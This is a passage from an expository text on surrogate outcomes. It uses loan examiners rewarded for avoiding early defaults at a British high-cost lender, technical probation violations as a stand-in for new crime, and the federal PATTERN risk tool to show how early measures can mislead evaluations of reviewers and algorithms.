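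A randomized comparison of early defaults can still rank reviewers wrongly if they prevent different kinds of failure. Take a group of loans that would have produced 100 defaults without review, 20 of them in the first year. One team is good at spotting false applications, and another is good at spotting people who are borrowing too much:

| | First-year defaults | Later defaults | All defaults |
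|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Team that spots false applications | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Team that spots overstretched borrowers | 18 | 52 | 70 |

After a year, the first team has halved early defaults and the second has reduced them by only a tenth, but in the end the second team prevents three times as many defaults as the first. Scaling up the early counts does not correct the ranking. A fifth of defaults normally come in the first year, so the usual correction would multiply the early counts by five and predict 50 defaults for the first team and 90 for the second.

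Yin and colleagues prove that, for most common patterns of timing, this correction errs in a predictable direction whenever defaults arrive faster or slower than in the past. In their example, a group's defaults arrive 30% faster than usual and its seven-year default rate is 10% lower than usual. After two years, the correction estimates that rate as 7% higher than usual. They also find that a young group's own early defaults provide very little information about how fast its defaults are arriving. In the same example, a lender that had to estimate the speed from those defaults would need 58 times as much data to estimate the default rate as precisely as if it knew the speed. A lender choosing between the two teams would do better to follow some of each team's loans for several more years.

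## Loan examiners judged on short-run default: a British lender

Loan reviewers who are paid to avoid early defaults may turn away customers who would have been profitable. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, found evidence of this at a British lender whose loan examiners' bonuses depended on defaults in the first few months. The examiners worked without an algorithm's advice, and the researchers built one afterwards solely to compare its choices with the examiners'. The study therefore can't show how many errors human review of an algorithm prevents, but it is unusual in measuring both the early outcome that the examiners were rewarded for and a later one.

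### The loans and the bonus

The lender made small loans to people with poor credit. First loans averaged £290 and lasted five and a half months, with weekly payments and an annual interest rate of 663%. Customers in good standing after a month could top up their loan, and many borrowed again later. The study covers 45,507 first-time applicants who visited a branch between May 2012 and December 2014, and the 254 examiners who saw them.

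Branches assigned applicants to examiners by blind rotation, which is close to random. Immigrants went only to examiners of the same background, while applicants born in Britain could go to any examiner on duty. The examiner looked at the applicant's credit history, asked about income and work, and decided on the spot. Applicants needed a minimum credit score, but above that the examiner was free to approve or refuse. Examiners could not change the loan amount, the interest rate or the payment schedule.

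Examiners earned a fixed salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that soon defaulted. Long-run profit did not affect their pay. In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) explain that waiting one to two years to judge an examiner seemed infeasible. Staff turnover over six months was 62%.

The researchers measured long-run profit as everything a customer paid minus everything the lender paid out, over the first loan and all later ones. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in this profit, while the number of loans a customer took explained 41%. The records stop in February 2015, so they cover nearly three years for the earliest applicants but only two or three months for the last. If applications came in evenly, the average applicant was followed for about 18 months. "Long-run"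 profit is therefore an incomplete outcome too, though it is measured much later than the one the bonus was based on.

### Finding the marginal cases

To judge where examiners set the threshold for approval, we need to look at marginal applicants, those whom one examiner would approve and another would refuse. The average borrower is a poor guide because almost any examiner would have approved many of the borrowers. However, loan files don't show which applicants were marginal.

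Random assignment solves this. Suppose a strict and a lenient examiner each see 1,000 applicants. Chance gives them about the same mix of people, so if the lenient one makes 100 more loans, those loans went to marginal applicants. Subtracting one examiner's totals from the other's shows what they were worth:

| | Strict examiner | Lenient examiner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 600 | 700 | 100 |
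| Defaults on first loans | 200 | 245 | 45 |
| Long-run profit | £153,600 | £187,000 | £33,400 |

The totals are invented, but the differences match the study's estimates for all applicants. A marginal borrower had a 45% chance of defaulting on the first loan but still brought in £334 on average. The strict examiner has fewer defaults, both in number and as a share of loans (33% against 35%), but earns the lender less, which is an example of the surrogate paradox.

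Refused applicants count as zero in both columns, which avoids the selective-labels problem for marginal cases. The comparison provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient examiner would refuse.

The actual analysis uses all 254 examiners. For each applicant, the researchers measured how lenient the examiner was with other applicants and estimated how much lending and profit rose with leniency. Dividing the rise in profit by the rise in lending gives the profit per marginal loan. Examiners varied enough for this, as the share of applicants who ended up with a loan differed by 36 percentage points between the strictest and most lenient examiners.

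The method depends on three assumptions. Applicants must be assigned to examiners as good as randomly, examiners must affect profit only by approving or refusing, and a lenient examiner must be willing to approve anyone a strict one would. The first two look sound, because strict and lenient examiners saw similar applicants, met them once and had no control over the terms. The third is harder to check, because an examiner could be lenient in general but unusually strict with, say, people who have just moved house. Examiners who were lenient with one group tended to be lenient with others, which gives the third assumption some support.

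### Similar default, very different profit

Dobbie and colleagues then estimated the profit and default risk of marginal applicants in each group:

| Marginal applicants | Long-run profit | Default on first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Native-born | £197 | 45.3% |
| Immigrant | £767 | 42.8% |
| Younger | £340 | 49.5% |
| Older | £688 | 35.1% |

Marginal immigrants brought in £570 more than marginal native-born applicants (95% confidence interval roughly £230 to £910). Older applicants brought in £348 more than younger ones (£28 to £668). Men and women differed by only £10. If examiners had chosen customers by long-run profit, the last immigrant they approved should have been worth about as much as the last native-born applicant. The £570 gap means they refused some immigrants who would have been more profitable than native-born applicants they accepted. Comparing average immigrant and native-born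 borrowers would have shown a gap of only £102.

None of the differences in default, the measure on which the bonus is based, is statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to confirm that examiners treated the groups equally by that measure, although the researchers take the result as confirmation. The interval for immigrants runs from 25 points less default to 20 points more. The estimated gap for older applicants is a large 14 points, and examiners may well have held them to a stricter standard on default too.

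Still, a manager who checked only early defaults would have seen no clear sign of a problem in how examiners treated immigrants. Other tests of lending bias have the same limitation. *How Costly is Noise* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a study of American lending, found that marginal minority borrowers defaulted 6.9% of the time and marginal non-minority borrowers 6.3%. These rates suggest equal treatment on default, but they don't show whether the two groups were equally profitable in the long run.

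### How an equal standard produces unequal results

The exact terms of the bonus are confidential, but if it paid £4 per loan and deducted £10 for each early default, an examiner would expect to gain by approving anyone with less than a 40% chance of early default. The examiner would then refuse an applicant with irregular earnings, a 45% chance of early default and an expected long-run profit of £600, but approve one with a steady wage, a 35% chance of early default and an expected long-run profit of £150. This could happen without any prejudice, since the examiner would be applying the same default standard to both.

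The study puts this into a simple model. An examiner approves an applicant from group *g* if

b × β_g × expected long-run profit ≥ t,

where *b* is the strength of the bonus, *t* is what approving a loan costs in the examiner's eyes, and β_g is how strongly long-run profit shows up in the short-run result for that group. Rearranging gives the profit an applicant must promise to be approved:

expected long-run profit ≥ t ÷ (b × β_g).

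If β is half as large for one group, its members must offer twice as much expected profit. β would have to be about a quarter as large for immigrants as for native-born applicants to explain the whole gap between £767 and £197.

The researchers suggest it might be lower because immigrants and older people had less cash to fall back on, so an unexpected bill or a bad week at work could make them miss early payments even if they paid well over time. Default did not necessarily mean that a customer was gone for good. *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2017), which seems to use the same lender's records, counts a loan as in default once it is at least a month late. Immigrant and older applicants also had lower credit scores than others with the same income, which fits the researchers' explanation. But the researchers could not test it because they had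 no record of customers' income and spending over time.

Dobbie and colleagues predicted each applicant's profit and default risk, and found that immigrants were more profitable than native-born applicants with the same default risk, as the explanation requires. However, the difference was only £38, and for older applicants it was £24. Each is about 7% of the gap it would need to explain, although these figures cover applicants in general and the difference may be wider among marginal ones. The short-run target pushes examiners toward the observed bias, but it is less clear whether it accounts for most of it.

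The obvious alternative explanation is prejudice, which the researchers consider unlikely because immigrants usually saw an examiner of their own background and the examiners tended to be older. This makes simple hostility less plausible, but people can also underrate their own group.

### Stricter examiners against an algorithm

If examiners were following the bonus, the extra people turned away by stricter examiners should have been likely defaulters, whatever their long-run value. To check, the researchers compared the most lenient fifth of examiners with the next fifth, who turned down 8.5 percentage points more applicants. They then took the loans made by the most lenient group and calculated what would have happened if a credit score or a machine-learning algorithm had picked the same number of people to refuse:

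| Who chose the extra refusals | Change in default rate | Change in average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter examiners | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| The lender's credit score | −0.5 points | +£9 |
| Algorithm trained on the outcome in that column | −4.8 points | +£38 |

The examiners had some skill at spotting early defaulters, since refusing people at random would have lowered the default rate by only 0.2 points. The paper calls them nearly as effective as the algorithm, but this overstates their effectiveness, because they achieved less than half of the algorithm's reduction. They did worse on profit than random refusals would have.

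More experienced examiners were slightly better than newer ones at avoiding default and relatively worse at choosing profitable customers. They may have learned to do what the bonus rewarded, or examiners who were good at earning it may have stayed longer. Either way, a lender that promoted examiners on their default record would have favoured those who did worse on profit.

The researchers estimate that an algorithm that chose customers by predicted long-run profit would have earned £163 (61%) more per applicant at the margin and £55 (21%) more per applicant overall. These figures are much less secure than the £38 in the table, which comes from the actual results of loans that the lender made. For the larger estimates, the researchers had to fill in profits for people who never borrowed, and they assumed that the algorithm's own predictions were perfectly accurate. The overall gain was 30%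 in the 2018 version, so the estimate is also sensitive to changes in the analysis.

The algorithm was designed to increase profit, while the examiners were working toward their bonus, so the gain does not show that software judges people better than examiners do. A different bonus might have closed part of the gap, but the lender did not try one.

### Does the gap prove bias?

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023) raise the main objection to the method in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. They prove that comparing marginal cases can give the wrong answer about bias even when the outcomes of those cases are known perfectly. The comparison works if each examiner has a single cutoff for each group, but it can fail if the cutoff also depends on other things researchers cannot see.

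Suppose an examiner approves applicants facing an emergency if the expected profit is at least £100, and all others if it is at least £300, regardless of nationality. If most native-born applicants who barely qualify have emergencies and most immigrants who barely qualify do not, the barely qualifying immigrants will be more profitable on average, even though the examiner treats immigrants and native-born applicants in the same situation alike.

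The model in the main text of the lending study assumes a single cutoff per group, so the test is valid if the model is right. Even then, as Canay and colleagues point out, a gap at the margin could reflect prejudice, mistaken predictions, or goals that the researchers did not measure. The case for blaming the bonus therefore depends on imprecise evidence about default.

This objection bears more on whether the examiners were biased than on whether early default was a good measure. Marginal immigrant applicants were more profitable whatever the examiners' reasons for refusing them, and early default did not reveal this. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* gives a narrower reading of such tests, in which a gap can show that decision-makers are not ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome they are supposed to pursue. That reading fits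 this case well because the lender wanted long-run profit, but its bonus rewarded examiners for avoiding short-run default.

Differences in cost are unlikely to explain the result. The profit measure leaves out expenses such as chasing late payments, which may have been higher for some groups. But to cancel the gap, the lender would have had to spend £570 more on each marginal immigrant, when first loans averaged £290.

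It is unknown how far the finding extends beyond this lender. Its loans were unusually expensive, its profits depended heavily on repeat customers, and it matched immigrants with examiners of the same background. For a mortgage lender, whose customers borrow once and repay for decades, early default and profit might diverge much less, or diverge for different groups. No published study seems to have repeated the test with another lender's examiners.

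### Profit for the lender, cost to the borrower

By this measure of profit, a marginal immigrant borrower who earned the lender £767 paid it £767 more than they borrowed, on average within about a year and a half. The examiners' refusals lost the lender money, but they did not necessarily harm the people refused. Dobbie and colleagues say they cannot estimate the effect on borrowers' welfare.

Repeat borrowing, the main source of profit, also worries the regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed British high-cost lenders in *Relending by high-cost lenders* (2020) and found that many made no profit on a customer's first loan. Of the repeat borrowers it surveyed, 45% regretted the additional borrowing, and 37% had missed rent, mortgage, utility or council tax payments in the previous six months to keep up with the loans. An algorithm trained to find the most profitable customers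 could select people like these.

Two other studies examined British borrowers. *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt) found that payday loans eased cash shortages only briefly and encouraged further borrowing. *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2021) found that taking a high-cost loan lowered people's credit scores and reduced their later bank credit, although it did not affect how well they repaid later debts. Borrowers whom lenders already regarded as high-risk when they applied did not suffer these effects.

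## Technical violations as a stand-in for new crime

Probation departments have their own version of the missed payment, which is the missed appointment. Probation lets a convicted person live at home under supervision instead of going to prison, and parole is supervision after a prison term. At the end of 2021, nearly four million Americans were under supervision of this kind, according to Sakoda (2024), in *Abolish or Reform?*

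In North Carolina, which Rose (2021) studied in *Who Gets a Second Chance?*, people on probation must pay court fees and a monthly supervision charge, report regularly to a probation officer, take drug tests, get permission to travel and try to keep a job. Breaking one of these rules without facing a new criminal charge is a technical violation. The officer can report it to a judge, who may give a warning, extend probation or revoke it. Revocation sends the person to jail or prison to serve the suspended sentence. Judges revoke probation in 45% of violation hearings, and in 85% of those where the officer recommends it.

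Violations are attractive as a surrogate because they are common and quick to record. Of the probation terms that began in North Carolina between 2006 and 2010, half included a violation for unpaid fees, 29% included one for failing to report, and only 4% included a new felony charge. An officer can record a missed appointment the same day, whereas a conviction requires an arrest and a court case. Someone checking whether a risk score ranked people correctly, or whether an officer was right to override it, would have far more data on violations than on convictions.

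Technical violations can stand in for new crime only if the people who break the rules are also the ones who commit crimes. Souryal (1996), in *Violations of Probation Release Conditions and Criminal Recidivism*, called this the "signalling" hypothesis and noted that it was common but largely untested. Researchers have tested it since, but not by comparing an algorithm alone with an algorithm plus human review. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary decisions by officers and judges.

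### Officers and rules help produce the violation

Suppose a risk score recommends light supervision for a man on parole, but an officer overrides it and chooses intensive supervision. The man must now attend weekly meetings and take more drug tests, which gives him more chances to violate his parole conditions. If he fails a test, the officer's decision will look right. Under light supervision, the same behaviour might have gone unnoticed, and the score would have looked right.

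In July 2018, Minnesota's prison system began choosing people for intensive supervision by their risk alone, rather than mostly by their offence. Duwe and McNeeley (2021), in *The Effects of Intensive Postrelease Correctional Supervision on Recidivism*, used the change to study 1,818 people released that year. Intensive supervision reduced new offences, including felonies and violent ones, but increased revocations for technical violations. An evaluator who saw only the revocations would have concluded that intensive supervision made people behave worse. Some of the fall in crime may have come from the revocations themselves, since people in prison cannot commit crimes outside it. Most earlier studies, however, found that intensive supervision made no difference to reoffending.

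Less supervision lowers the count. Illinois cut the supervision period for people released after less serious felonies from a year to six months, starting around the end of 2022. In *The Impacts of Parole Supervision*, Brinkman, Jordan and Neal (2026) found that the share who returned to prison within a year fell by 9 to 10 percentage points, from a level that the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute puts at about 22%. Almost all of the fall came from technical revocations, and new felony charges and convictions did not detectably change over 15 months. A risk score tested on returns to prison would then have seemed to overestimate these people's risk, although they were committing about as much crime as before.

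### Revocation hides what would have happened next

Once a judge revokes someone's probation, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a new crime if they had stayed on it, which is another instance of the selective-labels problem.

Suppose 100 people on supervised release break a rule and 100 do not. If all of them stayed free, police would arrest 40 of the rule-breakers and 30 of the others within a year, so breaking a rule is a mild warning sign. Now suppose judges revoke the release of half the rule-breakers, chosen at random, and jail them before anyone is arrested. Police will then arrest only 20 rule-breakers, compared with 30 of the others, which makes breaking a rule look like a sign of good behaviour. If the evaluator also counts the 50 revocations as failures, the total for rule-breakers rises to 70. Both totals are far from the 40 arrests that would have occurred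 without revocations.

Souryal's results may partly reflect this. The study followed about 1,000 people for a year at ten sites where the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had evaluated intensive supervision. People charged with a technical violation were generally less likely to be arrested than the others, whatever type of rule they had broken. Souryal thought being caught might have deterred them, or that some people tend to break rules while others commit crimes. The analysis adjusted for the possibility of confinement, but no adjustment can show what people would have done if they had stayed free. Timing could also contribute, because someone arrested and jailed in the second month has little chance to miss appointments in the tenth.

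### North Carolina stops most technical revocations

To learn what revoked people would have done if they had stayed free, researchers need a policy that leaves similar people at home. North Carolina introduced one for violations from 1 December 2011. Judges could then revoke probation only for a new crime or for absconding (fleeing supervision), unless the person had already been confined twice for violations. They could no longer revoke it for a first failed drug test or an unpaid fee.

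Rose compared people who started supervised probation before and after the reform. He used people on unsupervised probation as a control group to account for general trends in crime. People on unsupervised probation have no probation officer, and fewer than 1% of them had a technical revocation in their first year even before the reform.

Among supervised probationers, technical revocations in the first year fell by 5.3 percentage points, from about 15%. Arrests rose by 2.0 points, from about 29%. If the extra arrests were all of people whom judges would previously have revoked, the share of those people arrested was

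1.96 ÷ 5.32 ≈ 37%.

The other 63% were not arrested during the rest of their first year. Under the old rules, they would have gone to jail or prison.

Rose puts the 37% at roughly 10 points above the average arrest rate, which suggests that violations help predict future crime to some extent. But that average includes people whom judges revoked before the police could arrest them. Among people who would have avoided revocation under the new rules, Rose's figures imply an arrest rate of about 34%, three points below the 37%. The 37% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the difference could be zero. It could also be larger than three points, because revocation happens partway through the year, and people spared in their sixth month, for example, had only half the year left in which to be arrested.

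The following table applies Rose's error rates to 1,000 people who would not be revoked under the new rules:

| | Would be arrested within a year | Would not be arrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked under the old rules | 22 | 37 | 59 |
| Not revoked | 318 | 623 | 941 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Judges revoked 6.4% of future reoffenders and 5.6% of everyone else. As a test for new crime, revocation was therefore barely better than chance, with a sensitivity of 6% and a specificity of 94%. That comparison is more informative than the miss rate alone. Revocation missed 94% of future reoffenders mostly because judges revoked so few people. With only 59 revocations, even perfect judgement would have missed 83% of future arrests.

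These figures describe revocation, which is the usual response to only some violations. About 62% of probation terms include at least one violation, so counting every violation would flag many more future reoffenders, but also many more people who never reoffend.

### Did probationers behave differently?

The 37% figure is correct only if the reform changed arrests solely by keeping people out of jail and prison. If lighter punishment also made probationers less careful about breaking the law, some of the extra arrests would be of people whose probation judges would never have revoked, and the true share would be below 37%.

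Rose checked this by looking at arrests before a person's first recorded rule violation. Technical revocation could not have prevented these arrests under the old rules, so an increase would have suggested a change in behaviour. These arrests barely changed, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2% to 2%.

That is reassuring but not conclusive. A 2% increase would mean about 0.6 more arrests per 100 probationers, nearly a third of the increase that Rose attributes to the people spared revocation. Removing those arrests would lower the 37% to about 26%. The check would also miss people who became bolder only after their first violation, when they would previously have had most reason to fear prison. Rose later fitted a model that allows for changes in behaviour and found that the weekly risk of arrest increased by less than 0.1 percentage points. Rose calls this small, but even half that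 amount would add up to two or three arrests per 100 people over a year, more than the whole observed increase. The comparison of arrests before any violation is therefore more useful evidence than the model.

The 37% may be too low because the reform still let judges confine rule-breakers for up to 90 days, and people in confinement were unlikely to be arrested. Rose explains in *Online Appendix for “Who Gets a Second Chance?”* that the figure therefore measures reoffending under the new policy, which for some people included a short time in custody.

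### Different results for black and nonblack probationers

The average of 37% conceals a large difference by race:

| | Nonblack | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in technical revocations | 3.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Rise in arrests | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Share of those spared who were arrested | 56% | 31% |
| Average arrest rate for comparison | 31% | 38% |
| Revoked among those who would not have reoffended | 2.5% | 9.1% |

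(The average arrest rates are for people who would not be revoked under the new rules.)

Revocation was a crude but useful predictor of new crime among nonblack probationers, but it did not predict new crime among black probationers. Black probationers who faced revocation were, if anything, less likely than average to be arrested, though the confidence interval of roughly 20% to 41% includes the average.

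The reform nearly eliminated the racial gap in technical revocations but had little effect on the gap in arrests. Rose found that officers and judges treated black and nonblack probationers alike once they had broken the same rule, and that black officers were as likely as others to cite black probationers for administrative violations. This suggests that the gap came mainly from the rules, just as a default standard applied equally to all borrowers excluded more profitable immigrants. But such comparisons would not reveal a bias shared by all officers.

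Before the reform, black probationers had a 39% higher technical revocation rate than nonblack probationers, but only a 19% higher arrest rate. A risk score trained on technical revocations would have reflected the larger gap. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If police watch black probationers more closely, the 19% figure overstates the difference in offending, and technical revocation was an even worse guide to new crime among black probationers than the table suggests.

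### Unpaid fees, drug tests and missed meetings

The reform changed several rules at once, so its effects cannot show directly which violations best predict crime. Rose used the statistical model to simulate judges revoking probation for only some kinds of violation. The model draws on data about people who served more than one probation term, and about those who broke a rule, stayed free and were later arrested.

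Fee and fine violations were the worst stand-in for new crime. In the simulation for black men, enforcing drug rules instead of fee rules would catch 2 to 3 percentage points more of those who would reoffend within three years and imprison 12 points fewer of those who would not. Black men who could not pay were less likely to reoffend than those who could. Drug violations and failures to report performed about equally well.

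Timing is part of the reason. The people most likely to reoffend tend to do so early, while unpaid fees build up later, among those who have stayed out of trouble long enough to fall behind. The risk of technical revocation as a whole peaks around the middle of the first year. For the people most likely to reoffend, a technical violation therefore often comes too late to serve as an early outcome. Timing does not explain everything, because fee violations still performed badly when Rose counted violations that would have happened after an arrest.

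Unpaid fees are the most common violation, at 34% of all those recorded, but they are the weakest predictor of new crime. An evaluator who simply counts violations therefore gives them the most weight.

### A felony scale tested on violations

A more direct test comes from Washington State, where Campbell (2016), in *It's Not Technically a Crime*, measured how well a scale designed to predict new felonies predicted technical violations. According to Portland State University's summary of the study, Campbell followed 25,641 men and 5,942 women for two years after release.

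For men, the scale was significantly worse at predicting violations, both minor and serious, than at predicting felonies. It did somewhat better for absconding and for men with six or more minor violations. A prison system that judged the scale on ordinary violations would have underestimated how well it predicts felonies, and might have replaced it with one that was better at predicting violations such as missed appointments.

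Campbell found no significant difference for women, but this is weak evidence that violations are a good surrogate for them, because the sample was much smaller and women had fewer violations. The study showed that the characteristics that predict felonies in men are less useful for predicting violations. It did not test whether the people who broke rules were the ones who later committed crimes.

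*A Retrospective Study of the Role of Probation Revocation in Future Criminal Justice Involvement* (Northcutt Bohmert, Hatfield and colleagues, 2024) followed people for longer. It found that revocation predicted none of five measures of later contact with the justice system after accounting for other differences between people. This suggests that revocation adds little to what a department already knows about someone. The researchers interpret revocation as a sign that the person was already on a path of misconduct.

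The one exception was low-risk people, who were more likely to return to jail within five years if their probation was revoked for a technical violation. The researchers believe that revocation itself did the harm, which is plausible, since people can lose a job or a home when they are jailed. If so, revocation is an especially misleading surrogate for this group, because the officer's response to a missed appointment would help cause the return to jail that the missed appointment seemed to predict. However, the study did not randomly assign revocation, so unrecorded differences between people might also explain the result.

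### Where the studies disagree

In 2000, Kansas ended post-release supervision for some people leaving prison, then restored it in 2013. Sakoda found that when supervision ended, the share returning to prison within a year fell by 28.5 percentage points from 35%, and the racial gap in returns disappeared. When supervision resumed, returns rose by 17.5 points. Neither change had a detectable effect on reoffending. Unrelated events are unlikely to explain both results, because the two changes were opposite and more than a decade apart.

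Each policy change is a rough test of trial-level association:

| Policy | Technical revocations or returns to prison | New crime |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas ends supervision for some, 2000 | Down 28.5 points | No detectable change |
| North Carolina limits revocation, 2011 | Down 5.3 points | Arrests up 2.0 points |
| Kansas restores supervision, 2013 | Up 17.5 points | No detectable change |
| Minnesota uses intensive supervision, 2018 | Up | Down |
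| Illinois shortens supervision, about 2023 | Down 9 to 10 points | No detectable change |

Crime did not move in the same direction as violations in any of the five cases, though it would have if violations were a good surrogate. Five policies from four states are too few to estimate an association, and none of them changed how well anyone used a risk score. Still, they are strong evidence against judging a change in supervision by its effect on technical revocations.

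The results for crime itself differ partly because the studies counted different things. Rose counted arrests of all kinds, and most of the additional arrests did not lead to prison. Brinkman and colleagues counted felony charges, felony convictions and returns to prison for new crimes. An earlier version of Sakoda's Kansas study counted felony convictions that led to prison. An increase made up mostly of minor offences could therefore show up in Rose's study but not in the others.

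The policies also differed in that North Carolina's probationers still had to follow the rules, while Kansas and Illinois released people from supervision altogether. Brinkman and colleagues argue that this made people in Illinois less likely to offend, which offset the crimes committed by those who would otherwise have been in prison. Without supervision, people may find it easier to get housing and work, and those who behave well for six months no longer risk prison for a technical violation. That could be true, but another possible explanation is that few of the people spared revocation would have faced a felony charge within 15 months. The study would then have found no detectable change even if ending supervision had not improved anyone's behaviour.

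Souryal found that rule-breakers had fewer arrests, which seems to contradict Rose's finding that they had slightly more. The most likely reason is that Rose could observe people whom judges would once have revoked, and Souryal could not. Souryal's sample also included many people under intensive supervision, where officers detect more minor violations, so a violation may have been a weaker sign of new crime.

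### Technical violations in the federal figures

The Federal Bureau of Prisons counts people as reoffending if they are arrested again or returned to federal prison, even for a technical violation. By that definition, it reported that 12.4% of the 29,946 people released under the First Step Act by 2022 had reoffended. The act, a 2018 law meant to reduce reoffending, lets many federal prisoners earn earlier release by taking part in programmes. In *Technically Speaking*, an analysis for the Council on Criminal Justice, Bhati (2023) used additional data from the bureau to separate technical violations from new crimes. About 8.5% of those released had been arrested for a new crime, and 3.9% had returned to prison for a technical violation. Technical violations therefore made up 31% of the reported reoffending.

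Counting technical violations together with new crimes makes comparisons hard to interpret. In a later analysis, *First Step Act*, Bhati (2024) estimated a reoffending rate of 9.7% for a larger group released under the law, 55% lower than the 21.5% for similar people released before it. No one has published how much of the earlier group's reoffending was technical violations. If the share was also 31%, new crime was 55% lower too, but if it was half, new crime was only about 38% lower. Bhati does not attribute the difference to the law, since the two groups may differ in other ways and the pandemic disrupted policing and the courts.

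The score that helps decide how much earlier federal prisoners can leave is also based on an outcome that mixes technical violations with new crimes. PATTERN, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' risk tool, places each prisoner in one of four risk levels. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, and those who stay at the two lower levels earn another five. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) defines the tool's first outcome, general recidivism, as any rearrest, apart from most traffic offences, or any return to federal prison within three years. The second, violent recidivism, is a rearrest for a violent act. A return to prison for a technical violation therefore counts as general but not violent recidivism.

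That review used people released in the year to September 2019, of whom 44.8% met the general definition and 17.2% met the violent one. It does not report how many of the 44.8% had only a technical violation. The 31% from the First Step Act releases is not a substitute for that figure, because those people had lower assessed risk and, in many cases, less time to reoffend.

Technical returns could distort such a tool. Suppose that in each of two districts, 8.5% of people released from prison commit a new crime. Officers in one district return another 6% to prison for technical violations, and officers in the other return 2%. Counting both, the reoffending rates would be 14.5% and 10.5%. A tool trained on these rates would give extra points for any characteristic more common in the stricter district, and people with that characteristic could lose credit towards release. A reviewer who overrode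 a score that was too high would appear to have made a mistake if the person later went back to prison for missing appointments.

PATTERN ranks people fairly well by the outcomes it uses. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it scores the reoffender higher about 75% to 78% of the time. But the general scales overestimate risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people with the same score. If federal officers also return more Black people to prison for technical violations, as North Carolina's courts did before 2011, the scales overestimate Black people's risk of new crime even more.

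Outside experts and advocates have urged the government to consider a narrower definition of recidivism, such as new convictions, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023). In September 2023, the Federal Bureau of Prisons announced that it would develop a reconviction measure with the University of California, Berkeley. The institute could not say in its 2024 review when the data would be ready. That review is still the latest PATTERN revalidation listed on the bureau's *AG Reports on FSA* page.

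A reconviction measure would stop counting missed appointments as crimes, but it would be slower and miss crimes that never lead to a conviction. The bureau could make a similar change sooner by counting only rearrests, as the violent scales already do. But under either measure, someone sent back to prison for a technical violation would usually count as a success, because they would have little chance to commit a new crime outside prison.

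## What happens when reviewers are trained or rewarded on an early outcome

Reviewers judged on an early outcome can sometimes improve it without doing their work better. A probation officer who wants fewer technical violations can supervise people better or stop recording missed meetings. A loan officer can grant extensions that keep struggling borrowers from reaching 90 days late, and an endoscopist can use AI to raise the adenoma detection rate without inspecting the bowel more carefully. The early outcome may have predicted the final one well for years, but only while nobody was rewarded for improving it.

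A target can do damage even if nobody cheats. Reviewers have limited time and will look hardest for the failures that affect their bonus. At the British lender that paid examiners to avoid early default, the additional applicants refused by stricter examiners were more likely than average to default early, but also more profitable than average. Training can have the same effect without a bonus, because a reviewer who gets feedback only at six months learns about early failures but not later ones.

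Most research on this problem comes from advertising, subscriptions and online services, where companies can run thousands of experiments. It does not directly test people who review an algorithm's decisions.

### Fewer early failures, more late ones

Suppose the cases are loans in the earlier programme that randomly divides 20,000 cases into two groups of 10,000. Without review, 500 of the 10,000 loans in a group end badly; 300 miss payments in the first year and 200 fail later. The surrogate flags those 300 early failures and 5% of the 9,500 good loans (475), for a total of 775 flags.

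Now the lender pays reviewers to keep first-year flags down. They turn away applicants with irregular recent pay, which removes 100 early failures. In their place they accept people with steady jobs who are borrowing close to their limit, and 50 of these loans fail in the third year. That leaves 200 early failures and 250 late ones:

flags with review = 200 + 0.05 × 9,550 = 677.5

errors prevented, by the correction formula = (775 − 677.5) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 177

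errors prevented, in truth = 500 − 450 = 50

The last column of this table supposes that reviewers let in 120 extra late failures instead of 50:

| | No review | Review, 50 extra late failures | Review, 120 extra late failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early failures | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Late failures | 200 | 250 | 320 |
| All bad outcomes | 500 | 450 | 520 |
| Flags | 775 | 677.5 | 674 |
| Errors prevented, by the formula | | 177 | 184 |
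| Errors prevented, in truth | | 50 | −20 |

In the last column, review does more harm than good, but flags still fall by 101. The harmful reviewers look slightly better than the useful ones because each extra late failure replaces a good loan that might have been falsely flagged.

The formula is wrong because it assumes the surrogate catches 60% of bad loans in both groups. With review, it catches only 44% of them in the middle column and 38% in the last. The manager cannot discover this from first-year records, and collecting more of them would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Even if reviewers let in no extra late failures, the formula would show that they prevented 173 errors instead of 100.

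### Surrogate regret

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, measure how much an organisation loses by following the rule that is best for the surrogate. They call this loss surrogate regret. Suppose a reviewer can act or not act on each case, and let *x* stand for what the reviewer knows about it. Write τ_Y(x) for the average effect of acting on the final outcome in such cases, and τ_S(x) for the effect on the surrogate, with higher values better in both. The best rule for the final outcome, π_Y, is to act whenever τ_Y(x) is positive. The best rule for the surrogate, π_S, is to act whenever τ_S(x) is positive. Each rule equals 1 for "act" and 0 for "don't act". Then

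surrogate regret = E[Y under π_Y] − E[Y under π_S] = E[τ_Y(X) × (π_Y(X) − π_S(X))].

The loss, or regret, comes only from cases where the two rules disagree, each weighted by how much acting would change the final outcome. Xu and colleagues prove that the regret is zero exactly when following the surrogate rule never means acting where acting does harm or holding back where acting would help. A surrogate can therefore give the wrong size for every effect without causing any loss, provided it gives the right direction for each kind of case.

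A surrogate that correlates highly with the final outcome can still lead to the wrong decisions. In one of the paper's examples, a background trait strongly affects both the surrogate and the final outcome, so their correlation can be arbitrarily close to 1. But acting raises everyone's surrogate by one unit and lowers their final outcome by one unit. Following the surrogate would mean acting on everyone, when the best rule is to act on no one.

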